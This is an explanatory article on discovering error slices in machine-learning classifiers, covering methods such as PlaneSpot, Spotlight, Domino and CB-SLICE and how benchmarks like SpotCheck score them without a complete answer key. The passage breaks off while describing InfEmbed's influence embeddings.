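# Finding unknown failure modes in AI models and judging them without ground truth

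## Error slices and the methods that find them

An error slice is a subset of data whose members share a feature that a person can recognise, and on which a machine-learning model performs worse than on the data as a whole. Night photographs can form an error slice for an object detector, and Spanish product reviews can form one for a model trained on English. Developers look for slices because a slice is evidence of a failure mode, a recurring pattern of errors with a shared cause that they may be able to fix.

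Most datasets have labels for the task but few for anything else, such as whether an image shows a night scene. A slice discovery method is an algorithm that takes a trained model and some labelled data and returns candidate slices, without being given a list of groups to check.

The standard example is a well-known classifier of chest X-rays. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) reports that it was substantially worse at recognising a collapsed lung when the image showed no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did better on patients whom a doctor had already diagnosed than on those who still needed a diagnosis, and nobody could have seen this from its overall score.

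### How an average hides a failing group

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset built to produce this kind of failure. It consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (two kinds of forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so a network can classify most of them correctly by relying almost entirely on the background. This link between background and label is a spurious correlation, which holds for most training examples but not all. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

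*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) reports the accuracy of an ordinary image classifier trained on Waterbirds for each of the four groups, using validation images with roughly the same mix as the training set. The error counts and the bottom row below follow from the paper's group sizes and accuracies.

| Group | Images | Accuracy | Errors (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 2,722 | 99.4% | 16 |
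| Landbirds on water | 155 | 83.2% | 26 |
| Waterbirds on land | 44 | 75.0% | 11 |
| Waterbirds on water | 775 | 96.1% | 30 |
| All images | 3,696 | about 97.7% | 83 |

A model that classifies 97.7% of images correctly gets a quarter of the waterbirds on land wrong. These errors barely lower the average, because the group makes up 1.2% of the images. If the model had failed on all 44 of them, overall accuracy would still have been close to 97%. Sagawa and colleagues found a wider gap with a larger network, which was 97.3% accurate on average and 60.0% accurate on the worst group.

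The performance gap puts a number on the difference:

gap(G) = accuracy on a reference set − accuracy on group G

With all images as the reference, the gap for waterbirds on land is 97.7 − 75.0 = 22.7 percentage points. With all waterbirds as the reference, it is about 20 points, because the model is less accurate on waterbirds in general. Both references are legitimate, but a reported gap means little unless the reference set is also given. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compares a slice with everything outside it and counts the model as underperforming only if the difference exceeds a chosen margin, which is 10 points in the paper's experiments with trained models.

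Labelling errors in the dataset may account for some of the gap. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes a known mistake in Waterbirds, where three landbird species are labelled as waterbirds. A network that correctly classifies one of those birds as a landbird is therefore marked wrong.

Eyuboglu and colleagues look for slices on which the model underperforms and which are coherent by description, meaning that a domain expert could name the concept the members share. Members can also belong together by appearance or by the cause of their errors, and neither guarantees the other. High error and coherence are each easy to achieve alone. "Photographs of birds" is a coherent slice, but it is useless for debugging if the model performs well on it. Any handful of misclassified images has an error rate of 100%, but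 the images usually have nothing else in common.

The error requirement works badly by itself. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) sorted data by loss, the training penalty that grows as a prediction gets worse, for a model that classifies Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The examples with the highest loss were almost all reviews with the wrong rating attached, such as a furious complaint about a CD filed under four or five stars, so the sorting revealed noise in the labels and very little about the model.

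### What the methods work on

Slice discovery runs on held-out data, meaning labelled examples not used in training, because a model may make no errors on its training set. The network that scored 60.0% on its worst Waterbirds group at test time had classified every training image correctly, including those of waterbirds on land.

The methods measure how similar two inputs are by comparing their embeddings, because comparing raw pixels works poorly. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for an input, and similar inputs get similar lists. A classifier produces one as a by-product, in the last layer before its output. For ResNet-18, a common small image network, the list has 512 entries.

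Sohoni and colleagues argue that a failing group should be visible in the classifier's embedding space. A classifier's prediction is a fixed function of the input's embedding, so if two groups of the same class were distributed identically in that space, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. If it makes more errors on one group, the two distributions must differ, and a larger gap in error rates requires a larger difference. This is a good reason to search the model's own embedding, but the failing group may not form a distinct cluster.

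The alternative is to use an embedding from another model, such as CLIP, which is trained on images paired with text so that an image and a sentence describing it have similar embeddings. CLIP groups images by the features people tend to write about, whether or not the classifier under study uses those features. The better choice of embedding seems to depend on the type of failure. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that the classifier's own embedding was fairly competitive when a spurious correlation caused the errors, presumably because a classifier that relies on the background, for example, has to encode it. Outside embeddings did clearly better on slices that were rare or badly labelled.

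These coordinates have no names, unlike those in the networks described by Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of human-readable concepts, then predicts the label from those concepts alone. The prediction is f(g(x)), where g turns the input x into concepts and f turns the concepts into a label. Koh and colleagues used 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, for bird photographs, and ten clinical signs for grading arthritis in knee X-rays. Developers can train g and f independently, sequentially or jointly. Because the label depends on the input only through the concepts, a radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct that value and see whether the diagnosis changes.

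The original method requires concept annotations for the training data, though *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes several ways to convert an existing network. It is less clear how far the concept names can be trusted. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced predicted concepts back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful in it. The bottleneck also does not remove the underlying weakness. A bottleneck model that Konforti and colleagues trained on Waterbirds correctly classified only 47.7% of the waterbirds on land, well below the ordinary network in the table.

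### Slice discovery as a pipeline

*GH-ESD* (2025), which extends slice discovery to object detection and image segmentation, sorts most existing methods into those that combine recorded attributes and those that divide up an embedding space. The attribute-based methods are a natural fit for tables. *CASPER* (2026), on regression testing of systems built on language models, describes an early example called Slice Finder, which grows decision trees over the columns or searches through their combinations for subsets with significantly worse performance. This approach can only find slices that the columns describe, so it will miss a slice defined by the background if no column records it.

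Methods in the embedding family share a sequence of steps:

1. Represent each input by an embedding.
2. Optionally compress the embedding to fewer dimensions, since clustering is generally easier there.
3. Group the inputs, taking into account both how similar they are and how the model fared on them.
4. Rank the groups, so that a person with limited time sees the most important ones first.
5. Describe what the members of each group have in common.

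Step 3 usually involves a Gaussian mixture, a statistical model that treats the data points as draws from several bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, spread and share of the total. Fitting alternates between estimating the probability that each point came from each cloud and adjusting the clouds to match those probabilities. This repeats until the clouds settle, and each one is then a cluster. An ordinary Gaussian mixture groups points only by similarity, and the methods differ mainly in how they bring the errors into the clustering.

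### PlaneSpot, step by step

PlaneSpot is one of the simplest methods for finding error slices. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, along with a framework for testing such methods. They call an error slice a "blindspot". PlaneSpot handles one class at a time, such as the 819 waterbirds in the table.

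PlaneSpot first takes the classifier's embedding of each of the 819 images and its confidence that the image shows a waterbird. All the images show waterbirds and there are only two classes, so the classifier is clearly right when its confidence is near 1 and wrong when it is below 0.5.

Next, PlaneSpot uses scvis to compress the embeddings into a two-dimensional map, then rescales the coordinates to run from 0 to 1. Biologists developed scvis to identify cell types in genetic data. Plumb and colleagues chose it because both problems involve looking for possibly small groups of points in a space of many dimensions.

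Then comes the step that lets the errors in. PlaneSpot attaches the confidence as a third coordinate, multiplied by a weight w:

image → (map position 1, map position 2, w × confidence)

Suppose two waterbirds are next to each other on the map, and the classifier gives one a confidence of 0.95 and the other 0.20. The third coordinate separates them by 0.75w. If w is zero, the method clusters by similarity alone and could easily group a few failures with hundreds of successes. If w is very large, it sorts images almost entirely by confidence, and the clusters no longer have a common subject. Useful values lie in between. Plumb and colleagues tuned the settings on practice cases where they had planted the failures, but a developer with an ordinary model has no planted failures to tune on.

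PlaneSpot then clusters the three-dimensional points with a Gaussian mixture. It chooses the number of clusters using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that improves as the mixture fits the data more closely and worsens with each extra parameter.

Finally it ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors. The table shows why the product is a sensible choice. Suppose that the four groups there were clusters awaiting a ranking:

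| Group | Error rate | Errors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 16.8% | 26 | 4.4 |
| Waterbirds on land | 25.0% | 11 | 2.8 |
| Waterbirds on water | 3.9% | 30 | 1.2 |
| Landbirds on land | 0.6% | 16 | 0.1 |

Ranking by number of errors would put waterbirds on water first, though the model does about as well on them as it does overall. Ranking by error rate would put waterbirds on land first among the groups, which seems reasonable, but a cluster of just two misclassified images would rank above them all with an error rate of 100%. Multiplying the number of errors by the error rate puts both groups that break the spurious correlation at the top, and the cluster of two would score 2 and come third.

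The design has two drawbacks. Because confidence helps determine which cluster an example joins, a cluster can include a group's failures but leave out its successes, and its error rate then overstates the model's error rate on the whole group. Clustering each class separately also means that one cause can produce two slices. For example, a model that relies on the background does worse on both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, and a person has to recognize that the two slices share a cause.

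Modeling error slices as bell-shaped clouds is also a limitation. Plumb and colleagues could see previously documented failures in the flat maps of several large image datasets, but many appeared as small or oddly shaped patches that a standard clustering algorithm would be unlikely to return. They suggest letting a person draw the boundaries directly on the map, which is possible only because the map is flat.

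### GEORGE, Spotlight and Domino

The three methods that Plumb and colleagues had most to build on solve the grouping step differently, and each had a somewhat different purpose.

GEORGE, from Sohoni and colleagues, is the oldest of these methods and aims mainly to repair the classifier's failures. It too clusters the classifier's embedding one class at a time, after compressing it with UMAP, another mapping tool. It then uses the clusters in place of the missing group labels and trains a new model to do as well as possible on its worst cluster. Sohoni and colleagues first tried ordinary clustering, including Gaussian mixtures, but it often missed small clusters even when they were well separated. The classifier frequently failed on those small clusters, so GEORGE splits the data more finely than seems necessary and then discards the splits that look spurious.

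GEORGE forms its clusters mainly by similarity, so a cluster can mix the group a model fails on with many other images. In every run on Waterbirds, one cluster captured at least 91% of the waterbirds on land, but these images could make up as little as 19% of that cluster. The clusters were still good enough to improve the retrained model considerably, but a person looking through a cluster with so few of these images to learn what was wrong would mostly have seen other images.

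Spotlight, the method of d'Eon and colleagues, drops the idea of dividing up the whole space. It looks for one region where the loss is high. Each input gets a weight that depends on its distance from a movable centre:

weight = max(1 − τ × distance², 0)

Here τ controls how tight the beam is. Spotlight adjusts the centre and τ to maximise the weighted average loss, while keeping the sum of the weights at or above a minimum size S. Without this constraint, the beam would shrink onto the single example with the highest loss. After finding a region, Spotlight scales down the losses there and searches for the next one.

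The choice of spotlight size, S, matters a good deal. d'Eon and colleagues tried sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data and found that small spotlights showed no visible theme and large ones included too much. They settled on 2% for images and 5% for everything else. On a classifier that guesses gender from faces, successive spotlights picked out groups including faces in profile, young children, and faces in shadow. On the Amazon reviews, the first spotlight consisted of reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative. d'Eon and colleagues describe their results on chest X-rays and a question-answering task as more ambiguous. Because Spotlight ignores class boundaries, it can find a region where the model confuses several classes, which neither GEORGE nor PlaneSpot can return as one slice.

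Domino went back to the mixture model and made it aware of errors from the inside. Eyuboglu and colleagues start from CLIP or a similar embedding that covers both inputs and text. Each cluster in their mixture has a typical location in that space, as usual, and also a typical true label and a typical prediction. An input with embedding z, true label y and prediction ŷ fits a cluster to the extent that this product is large:

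P(cluster) × P(z | cluster) × P(y | cluster)^γ × P(ŷ | cluster)^γ

Domino's exponent γ plays a similar role to w in PlaneSpot. At zero, Domino fits an ordinary mixture model; higher values favour clusters whose members share one kind of mistake, such as land scenes that the model calls waterbirds. PlaneSpot's confidence coordinate measures how sure the model was of the right class, whereas Domino's terms also record which wrong answer it gave. This difference matters more as the number of classes grows.

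Domino was also the first of these methods to name its slices automatically, which is the last step of the pipeline. CLIP embeds text and images in the same space, so Domino can average the embeddings of a slice, subtract the average for the slice's most common class, and search a large set of phrases for the one that best matches the remaining direction. The subtraction keeps Domino from just returning the name of the class, such as "bird", for every slice. GEORGE, Spotlight and PlaneSpot return sets of inputs that a person then has to name.

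Most later methods change individual steps of this sequence. Konforti and colleagues cluster errors by the predicted concepts of a concept bottleneck model, so each dimension used for clustering is a named concept. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a human labeller to the grouping step. The algorithm proposes examples, the labeller confirms or rejects each as a member of the slice, and the next round starts from the enlarged set of confirmed labels.

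## Known, unknown and unmatched failure modes

If a developer suspects that a classifier does badly on photographs of waterbirds on land, she can confirm this without a slice discovery method. She collects labelled examples, runs the classifier on them and computes the performance gap. The main difficulties are finding enough photographs and choosing a sensible reference set.

Recovering a failure is harder. A slice discovery method has to return waterbirds on land as one of its slices without any hint about backgrounds. The experimenters can score the result because they know which group the method should find.

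Discovering a failure mode means finding a group of failures that nobody has already listed. This is the main reason to use a discovery method, since developers can check their existing suspicions with less effort. However, there is no known right answer to check such a discovery against.

Benchmarks mostly measure recovery. Eyuboglu and colleagues formalize the usual criterion, which requires that for each predefined group, at least one returned slice contains that group with a precision above some threshold. The criterion places no condition on the other slices, so a method could return one good slice and twenty meaningless ones and still pass. It would also get no credit for an extra slice that captured a real failure nobody had listed.

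### Precision@10 and matched group frequency

The most common score is Precision@10. For a predefined group G and a discovered slice S, take the ten inputs that belong most strongly to S:

P10(G, S) = (number of those ten inputs that belong to G) / 10

Each group's best match is the slice with the highest value, and the score averages these best values:

Precision@10 = average over groups G of [ max over slices S of P10(G, S) ]

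Ten inputs can say little about a slice with hundreds of members. Konforti and colleagues therefore also report matched group frequency (MGF), which keeps the same pairing but looks at the whole slice. If M(G) is the best match for group G, and the bars count members:

MGF = average over groups G of |M(G) ∩ G| / |M(G)|

Both averages run over groups, so a slice that is no group's best match has no effect on either number.

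On Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues ran their method, CB-SLICE, on a concept bottleneck model whose two parts they had trained jointly. The method returned ten slices, but the answer key has only two groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. CB-SLICE scored 0.83 on Precision@10 and 0.76 on MGF. At most two slices determine those scores, so at least eight are unscored. Replacing those eight with random sets of photographs would not change either score, unless a random set matched a group better.

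The unscored slices may well contain much of what the model gets wrong. The paper's group sizes and accuracies imply about 95 errors on the validation images:

| Group | In the answer key? | Errors (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | yes | 30 |
| Waterbirds on land | yes | 16 |
| Waterbirds on water | no | 41 |
| Landbirds on land | no | 8 |

The two predefined groups have by far the highest error rates, but 49 of the errors, slightly more than half, lie outside them. CB-SLICE clusters only misclassified images, so it must also assign these 49 to slices, and most of them probably end up in slices that nobody scores.

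The same counts are a reason for some caution in comparing methods. If a method only sorted the errors by true class, its slice of misclassified landbirds would be 79% landbirds on water (30 of 38), and its slice of misclassified waterbirds would be 28% waterbirds on land (16 of 57). Ten random images from each slice would give a Precision@10 of a little over 0.5. CB-SLICE scores much higher than that. Domino scored 0.62 on the same model and GEORGE 0.18, but those two methods also cluster correctly classified images, which makes their task harder.

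Because Precision@10 uses the best match, adding slices to a method's output can raise its score but never lower it. In this comparison, CB-SLICE had ten slices, Domino and GEORGE had four each, and Spotlight had two.

### Two rules for "unmatched"

An unmatched slice corresponds to no predefined group, which can reasonably be decided in two ways. A slice can count as unmatched if it is not the best match for any group, a rule that follows from the pairing in Precision@10, or if its precision falls below a threshold for every group. Plumb and colleagues use a threshold, assigning a slice to a group if at least 80% of its members are in that group.

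The rules can disagree in both directions. Here are four invented slices of ten misclassified images each:

| Slice | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Other images | Best-match rule | Threshold rule (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | matched | matched |
| B | 9 | 0 | 1 | unmatched | matched |
| C | 0 | 4 | 6 | matched | unmatched |
| D | 1 | 0 | 9 | unmatched | unmatched |

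Slice B contains more examples of a failure that slice A has already found, so it is not a new discovery. Slice C contains mostly other images, and the best-match rule pairs it with waterbirds on land only because no other slice matches that group better. Such poor matches also occurred in practice when Spotlight scored 0.0 on the jointly trained Waterbirds model. The slices matched to the two groups had no members of those groups among their ten most typical images.

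The best-match rule also makes the number of unmatched slices depend almost entirely on the number of slices and groups. With ten slices and two groups, eight or nine slices go unmatched, whatever they contain. The threshold rule seems better for deciding which slices might be new, although researchers have to choose the threshold. Plumb and colleagues lowered theirs to 50% for real photographs, so a slice with 60% precision would count as matched in that experiment but not in their other one.

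### What an unmatched slice can be

An unmatched slice may be a new failure. Konforti and colleagues report one such failure in a network that adds two handwritten digits. The network reads some 3s on the right-hand side as 2s, an error that was not in the answer key. The researchers judge unmatched slices only by looking at examples, because they have no answer to compare them with.

A slice can also cover only part of a known failure. Plumb and colleagues examined a network's documented weakness with neckties in photographs without people. Some of those photographs show cats wearing ties, and the network's embedding places them far from the others. A method would probably return the cat photographs as a separate slice, and the best-match rule could easily count that slice as unmatched.

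Conversely, a slice can be classed as unmatched even though every image in it comes from a known failure. If half the images show landbirds on water and half show waterbirds on land, the slice's precision is 50% for each group, which is below the 80% threshold.

Label errors produce slices that look especially convincing. The mislabelled landbirds in Waterbirds would form a coherent slice with a large performance gap, but the remedy is to correct the dataset.

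The last possibility is noise, and Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that some of their slices reflect failures with no systematic cause. With about 95 errors in ten slices, the average slice has fewer than ten images. A clustering algorithm set to produce ten clusters will also do so even if the errors don't have ten causes.

A single slice can be several of these at once, for example a few images of a real new failure mixed with unrelated mistakes.

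### Pure slices or complete ones

The number of fragments a method produces depends partly on what its designers reward. MGF favours homogeneous slices, whose members nearly all come from one group, and does not penalise a method for splitting that group into several slices. The alternative is to reward completeness, which is highest when all members of a group are in the same slice.

Konforti and colleagues defend the preference for homogeneity by arguing that a predefined group can contain several failures with different causes. For example, blond men are a predefined group in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, but a classifier might fail on the young ones for one reason and on those with rosy cheeks for another. A complete slice would combine these failures. Separating them into smaller, more homogeneous slices should make each failure easier to repair.

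Favoring homogeneous slices makes some sense, especially when a person has to work out what the images in a slice have in common. But homogeneity is a flawed target, since a slice with one image is perfectly homogeneous. Plumb and colleagues also point out that narrow slices can mislead. In some examples from the Domino paper, the planted failures concerned people wearing glasses, people with brown hair and smiling people, but Domino returned men wearing glasses, women with brown hair and smiling women. Someone looking at those slices could conclude that the model had a gender bias, although none of the planted failures involved gender.

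*Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2023) scores slices for homogeneity and completeness in a benchmark for language models. A slice is homogeneous if it doesn't mix errors with different features, and complete if it contains all the errors that share a feature. The two scores can differ widely. On a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the paper's own method scored 13 out of 100 for homogeneity and 79 for completeness.

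The compromise in Plumb and colleagues' scoring seems better than choosing one side. Each slice must first be pure enough to belong to a group. All the slices that belong to the group are then pooled, and the pool must cover most of the group:

coverage(G) = |(union of slices that belong to G) ∩ G| / |G|

A method that returns both "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" gets full credit for finding "zebras", because the two groups together cover it. If most of the zebras appear without people, returning only "zebras with people" is not enough for full credit.

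### SpotCheck and the false discovery rate

Experimenters can't use any of these scores to distinguish a new failure from noise. They need a complete list of everything the model gets wrong to do that, and Plumb and colleagues built a testing framework, SpotCheck, to provide one.

SpotCheck draws simple images containing squares, rectangles, circles and text, and trains a network to detect whether an image contains a square. The shapes vary in size, colour and texture, and the background varies too. In the main experiments, six to eight such features vary within each dataset. A planted failure is a combination of five to seven feature values, such as images with a speckled background, a striped blue square and some text. SpotCheck plants it by mislabelling every training image with that combination. The test images all have correct labels.

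Plumb and colleagues generated 100 configurations, each consisting of its own dataset and a network with one to three planted failures. The networks were about 99% accurate outside the planted groups and almost always wrong inside them. With so few errors outside the planted groups, another failing group is very unlikely, so the list of planted failures is effectively complete.

A complete key makes it possible to compute two rates:

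discovery rate = share of planted failures with coverage of at least 80%

false discovery rate = share of returned slices that belong to no planted failure

With an incomplete key, the second formula would count real but unlisted failures as false. The key for an ordinary network is always incomplete, because nobody can check the network's performance on every coherent subset of a dataset.

Even a complete list of failure modes may not be the only correct one. Suppose a network fails on every image that has a circle or a grey background. One correct description is "images with a circle" and "grey images without a circle". Another is "grey images" and "white images with a circle". Both describe the same errors, but a method that returned the second pair could score zero against the first. SpotCheck avoids planting sets of failures that can be described in more than one way. Nobody can rule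 out such sets in natural data, so an unmatched slice may also be a known failure with its boundary drawn differently.

The experiments compared PlaneSpot, Spotlight, Domino and Barlow, an older method that fits a decision tree to another network's embedding. Each could return up to ten slices. Plumb and colleagues then repeated the experiments with photographs from COCO, a large dataset of everyday scenes, where the task was to detect an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture. The planted failures were groups such as zebras, or elephants with people.

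| Method | Discovery rate, SpotCheck | False discovery rate, SpotCheck | Discovery rate, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

The false discovery rates cover only part of the output. Plumb and colleagues counted slices only as far down each ranked list as they needed to compute the discovery rate, and they left out configurations in which a method found nothing. The cutoff is sensible because it avoids penalizing a method for returning ten slices when there were at most three failures to find. But PlaneSpot's 2% doesn't measure the share of false slices among all ten, and slices further down the list are probably worse.

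Some of the false discoveries combine several planted failures. Plumb and colleagues traced the images from failures that a method had missed. For PlaneSpot, 57% of those images were in these combined slices, compared with 33% to 39% for the other methods. They then looked at the ten configurations where PlaneSpot merged failures most heavily. In eight, the failures were easy to tell apart by eye on its two-dimensional map, so the clustering had merged failures that the embedding had separated.

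All four methods found a smaller share of the failures as the number of failures per network rose from one to three, and the false discovery rate went up. This matters because earlier benchmarks mostly planted a single failure, while an ordinary network may have many. Results also depend on a method's settings. On the practice configurations, PlaneSpot found 57% of the failures when it ignored the classifier's confidence and 95% when it gave that confidence the best weight.

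The drop on COCO is large, and the table understates it because the COCO experiments required only 50% precision and 50% coverage. Even by that looser standard, the best method missed more than half of the planted failures. Domino also overtook Spotlight, which Plumb and colleagues attribute partly to Domino's CLIP embedding, which probably suits photographs better than drawings of squares. They report no false discovery rate for COCO because a network trained on real photographs has failures that nobody planted.

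### Domino's 1,235 settings

Eyuboglu and colleagues had faced the same problem on a larger scale. Their benchmark has 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a trained model and at least one group on which the model does worse. Most use photographs (984), and the rest use chest X-rays (221) and recordings of brain activity (30). The underperforming groups are of three types:

- Rare groups make up between 1% and 10% of their class in the training data.
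- Correlation groups break a link between the label and some other attribute, with a correlation between 0.2 and 0.8.
- Groups with noisy labels have between 1% and 30% of their labels wrong.

Domino identified the listed group in 36% of the settings, and earlier methods did so in no more than 23%. The other 64% can't be treated as Domino's failure rate, because a method that misses the listed group may have found a different real one. Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that a trained model may also underperform on coherent groups that the benchmark doesn't list.

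To get around this, they also ran tests with simulated models, which are just rules for generating predictions. For photographs, the simulated model was right 75% of the time outside the chosen group and 40% of the time inside it, with the errors outside spread at random. Any other group a method finds is therefore almost certainly noise. Domino often did better on simulated models than on trained ones, which fits the idea that unlisted failures interfere with tests on trained models. But this is weak evidence, because the simulated models also had larger performance gaps, which are easier to find.

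In the benchmark, Eyuboglu and colleagues included a baseline that just sorts inputs by true label and predicted label, without using an embedding. On correlation groups in photographs, it beat Domino's clustering. Waterbirds is a dataset of this kind, so a good score on it may be weaker evidence that a method can find hidden groups than it seems.

### Do planted failures resemble natural ones?

Planting makes scoring possible, but the results carry over only if methods find natural failures about as easily as planted ones. Plumb and colleagues call this an open question. Their attempts at gentler ways of planting failures suggest that the difference could be substantial. They tried each on 50 configurations:

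| How they planted the failures | Configurations in which the network learned them |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels for 50% of the group | 36 of 50 |
| Wrong labels for 30% of the group | 5 of 50 |
| No training images from the group | 0 of 50 |

Mislabelling the whole group worked every time, so they used that method. The bottom row is surprising because a lack of training examples is a standard explanation for natural failures. In images this simple, a network that has learned to recognise squares apparently recognises them in combinations it has never seen.

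Noisy labels cause every planted failure in SpotCheck and the COCO experiments, but real failures seem to usually have other causes. Eyuboglu and colleagues list 13 examples from the literature. By their classification, seven involve a misleading correlation, such as skin-cancer detectors that rely on the ink dermatologists use to mark suspicious spots. Five involve groups that are rare in the training data, such as African American speakers in speech recognition. Only one involves noisy labels.

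Natural failures are usually partial as well. The ordinary Waterbirds classifier still correctly classifies three quarters of the waterbirds on land. A SpotCheck network misclassifies almost everything in a planted group, which should make the group much easier to find.

The way failures are planted may also favour some discovery methods over others. To get a planted group consistently wrong, a network has to separate that group from everything else in its embedding. PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which came first and second on SpotCheck, search that embedding. A network that fails on a group because it saw few training examples of it need not separate the group this way. The SpotCheck discovery rates are probably too optimistic for natural failures, and the ranking of methods may not hold for them either.

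The difficulty remains with real photographs. Plumb and colleagues had to discard 25 of their 90 main COCO configurations because the network did not learn all of the planted failures, even though every label in those groups was wrong. The discarded configurations tended to involve more specific groups, which are also the hardest for methods to find. Even when a network did underperform on a planted group, most of the errors could have come from a smaller group within it.

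### Expert-annotated benchmarks

Another way to build an answer key is to have experts study real errors. *GH-ESD* built its GESD benchmark for object detection and segmentation this way. It collected the mistakes that four detectors and a segmentation model made on more than 12,000 images of everyday scenes, streets and faces. Three senior computer vision researchers looked through these mistakes and defined 42 failure patterns, such as bicycles partly hidden by a person and dumpsters that look like trucks. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching individual errors to the patterns.

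The errors are real, which deals with the worry about planted failures. Many also depend on how objects relate to each other, which a benchmark based on backgrounds or hair colour would miss. But the list is limited to what three people noticed, and the last step in building GESD removes any other errors. It replaces the model's prediction with the correct answer for every object outside the 42 slices, so that unknown errors don't interfere with the scoring.

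The replacement makes the answer key complete, much as Eyuboglu and colleagues' simulated models do, and has a similar drawback. If one of the detectors had a failure beyond the 42 listed, its errors are no longer in the data, so no method can find it. The GH-ESD method produced 102 descriptions of possible failures, and a language model judged 74% of them to be related to a listed slice. Some of the other 26% might be true of the original detectors, but GESD can only count them as wrong. The benchmark is therefore a better test of recovery, because its list is longer and more realistic, but it does not test discovery. *GH-ESD* says that the space of possible failures in real deployments is open-ended.

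The benchmark from Hua and colleagues also has a list of 38 sentence features, such as length, negation and the religion of the people mentioned. A slice whose examples share only something outside the list gets no explanation. However, one of the benchmark's tests does not depend on the list, so a slice can do well on it even if nobody has a name for what its examples share. The test fits a method on labelled data, uses it to sort new examples into slices without showing it their labels, and counts how many examples in the error slices the model gets wrong.

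For BERT, a widely used language model, an average of 63% of the examples flagged by Hua and colleagues' own method were errors, compared with 31% of examples chosen at random. Domino's figure was 51%, about the same as for picking the predictions in which the model was least confident. The test pools all the error slices, so a good result shows that together they contain information about where the model fails, but that result could come from a few strong slices even if many others are useless. Judging a single unmatched slice requires evidence about that slice. Plumb and colleagues suggest having people describe it in words and then measuring the model's accuracy on new images that fit the description.

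## Measuring coherence without group labels

A developer with a pile of unmatched slices needs some way to pick out the ones worth a closer look. Error rates are easy to compute. Coherence is harder, and researchers have proposed several scores for it that need no list of predefined groups. The scores measure different things, because "coherent" has three meanings in this literature:

| Coherence | What the members share | How to measure it |
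|---|---|---|
| By appearance | They lie close together in an embedding | Count how many near neighbours are in the same slice |
| By description | They fit one statement in words | Check each member against the statement |
| By cause of error | The model gets them wrong for the same reason | Compare the training examples that influence them |

A slice can be coherent in one of these ways and not in the others. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) tested a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found a slice that combined vine snakes with analogue clocks. It is hard to think of a useful description that covers both, and the slice is coherent by cause and little else. The training images that most harmed the model's predictions on this slice all showed a clock hand, which the network apparently processes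 much like a thin snake.

Images in a slice can also look alike without sharing a cause of failure. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports a slice of chest X-rays from ill patients in which every sampled image was a frontal view. The classifier recognised illness in 31.5% of the slice, compared with 45.5% of ill patients overall. One description fits these images well, but the model could have missed the illness for different reasons in different images.

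Even a good description of a failing group can leave out the cause of the failures. Landbirds on water are a group defined by a single description, yet the concept bottleneck models that Konforti and colleagues trained classified about 80% of them correctly. In one slice of the failures, the network had also misclassified the birds' size as medium. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds, so the water background and the wrong size together pushed the network towards classifying these landbirds as waterbirds.

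### Scoring the fit to a description

Coherence by description is fairly simple to measure once there is a description. *GH-ESD* does this with a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and answers in text. The question is whether a marked object fits a description such as "bicycle at night", and the method compares the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no":

fit = e^(yes score) / (e^(yes score) + e^(no score))

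Raw scores of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no" give a fit of 0.88. *GH-ESD* then keeps a description only if errors become more common as the fit increases. Requiring more than coherence is justified, because Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) found in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* that the number of images in a slice that matched a person's description did not predict whether the description was correct.

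The default version of the test looks lenient, though. It slides a window along the objects in order of fit, takes the steepest slope in any window, and accepts the description if that slope exceeds 0.2. Windows can contain as few as five objects. If five objects have fits of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94 and the detector misses only the last one, the slope is 20. *GH-ESD* also has a version that requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 and a p-value below 0.05, which fewer descriptions should pass by chance.

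### InfEmbed: wrong for the same reason

Wang and colleagues' method, InfEmbed, tries to measure coherence by cause directly. A trained model's predictions come from its training data, so they look for the cause of an error there. The influence of a training example t on a test example z is the amount by which the loss on z would change if the developer removed t and trained the model again. Retraining once for every example would be far too slow, so InfEmbed uses a standard approximation:

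influence(t, z) ≈ g(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

The gradient g measures how the loss on an example responds to small changes in each of the model's parameters. The matrix H describes how the training loss curves around the trained model. Influence is positive when removing t would increase the loss on z, which means t helps, and negative when t hurts.

Each test example now has a long list of influences, one for every training example. Wang and colleagues call this list its influence explanation, and they define two errors as having the same cause if their lists are similar. With a million training images, each list would have a million entries, so InfEmbed replaces it with an influence embedding μ, usually of 100 numbers, chosen so that

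influence(t, z) ≈ μ(t) · μ(z)

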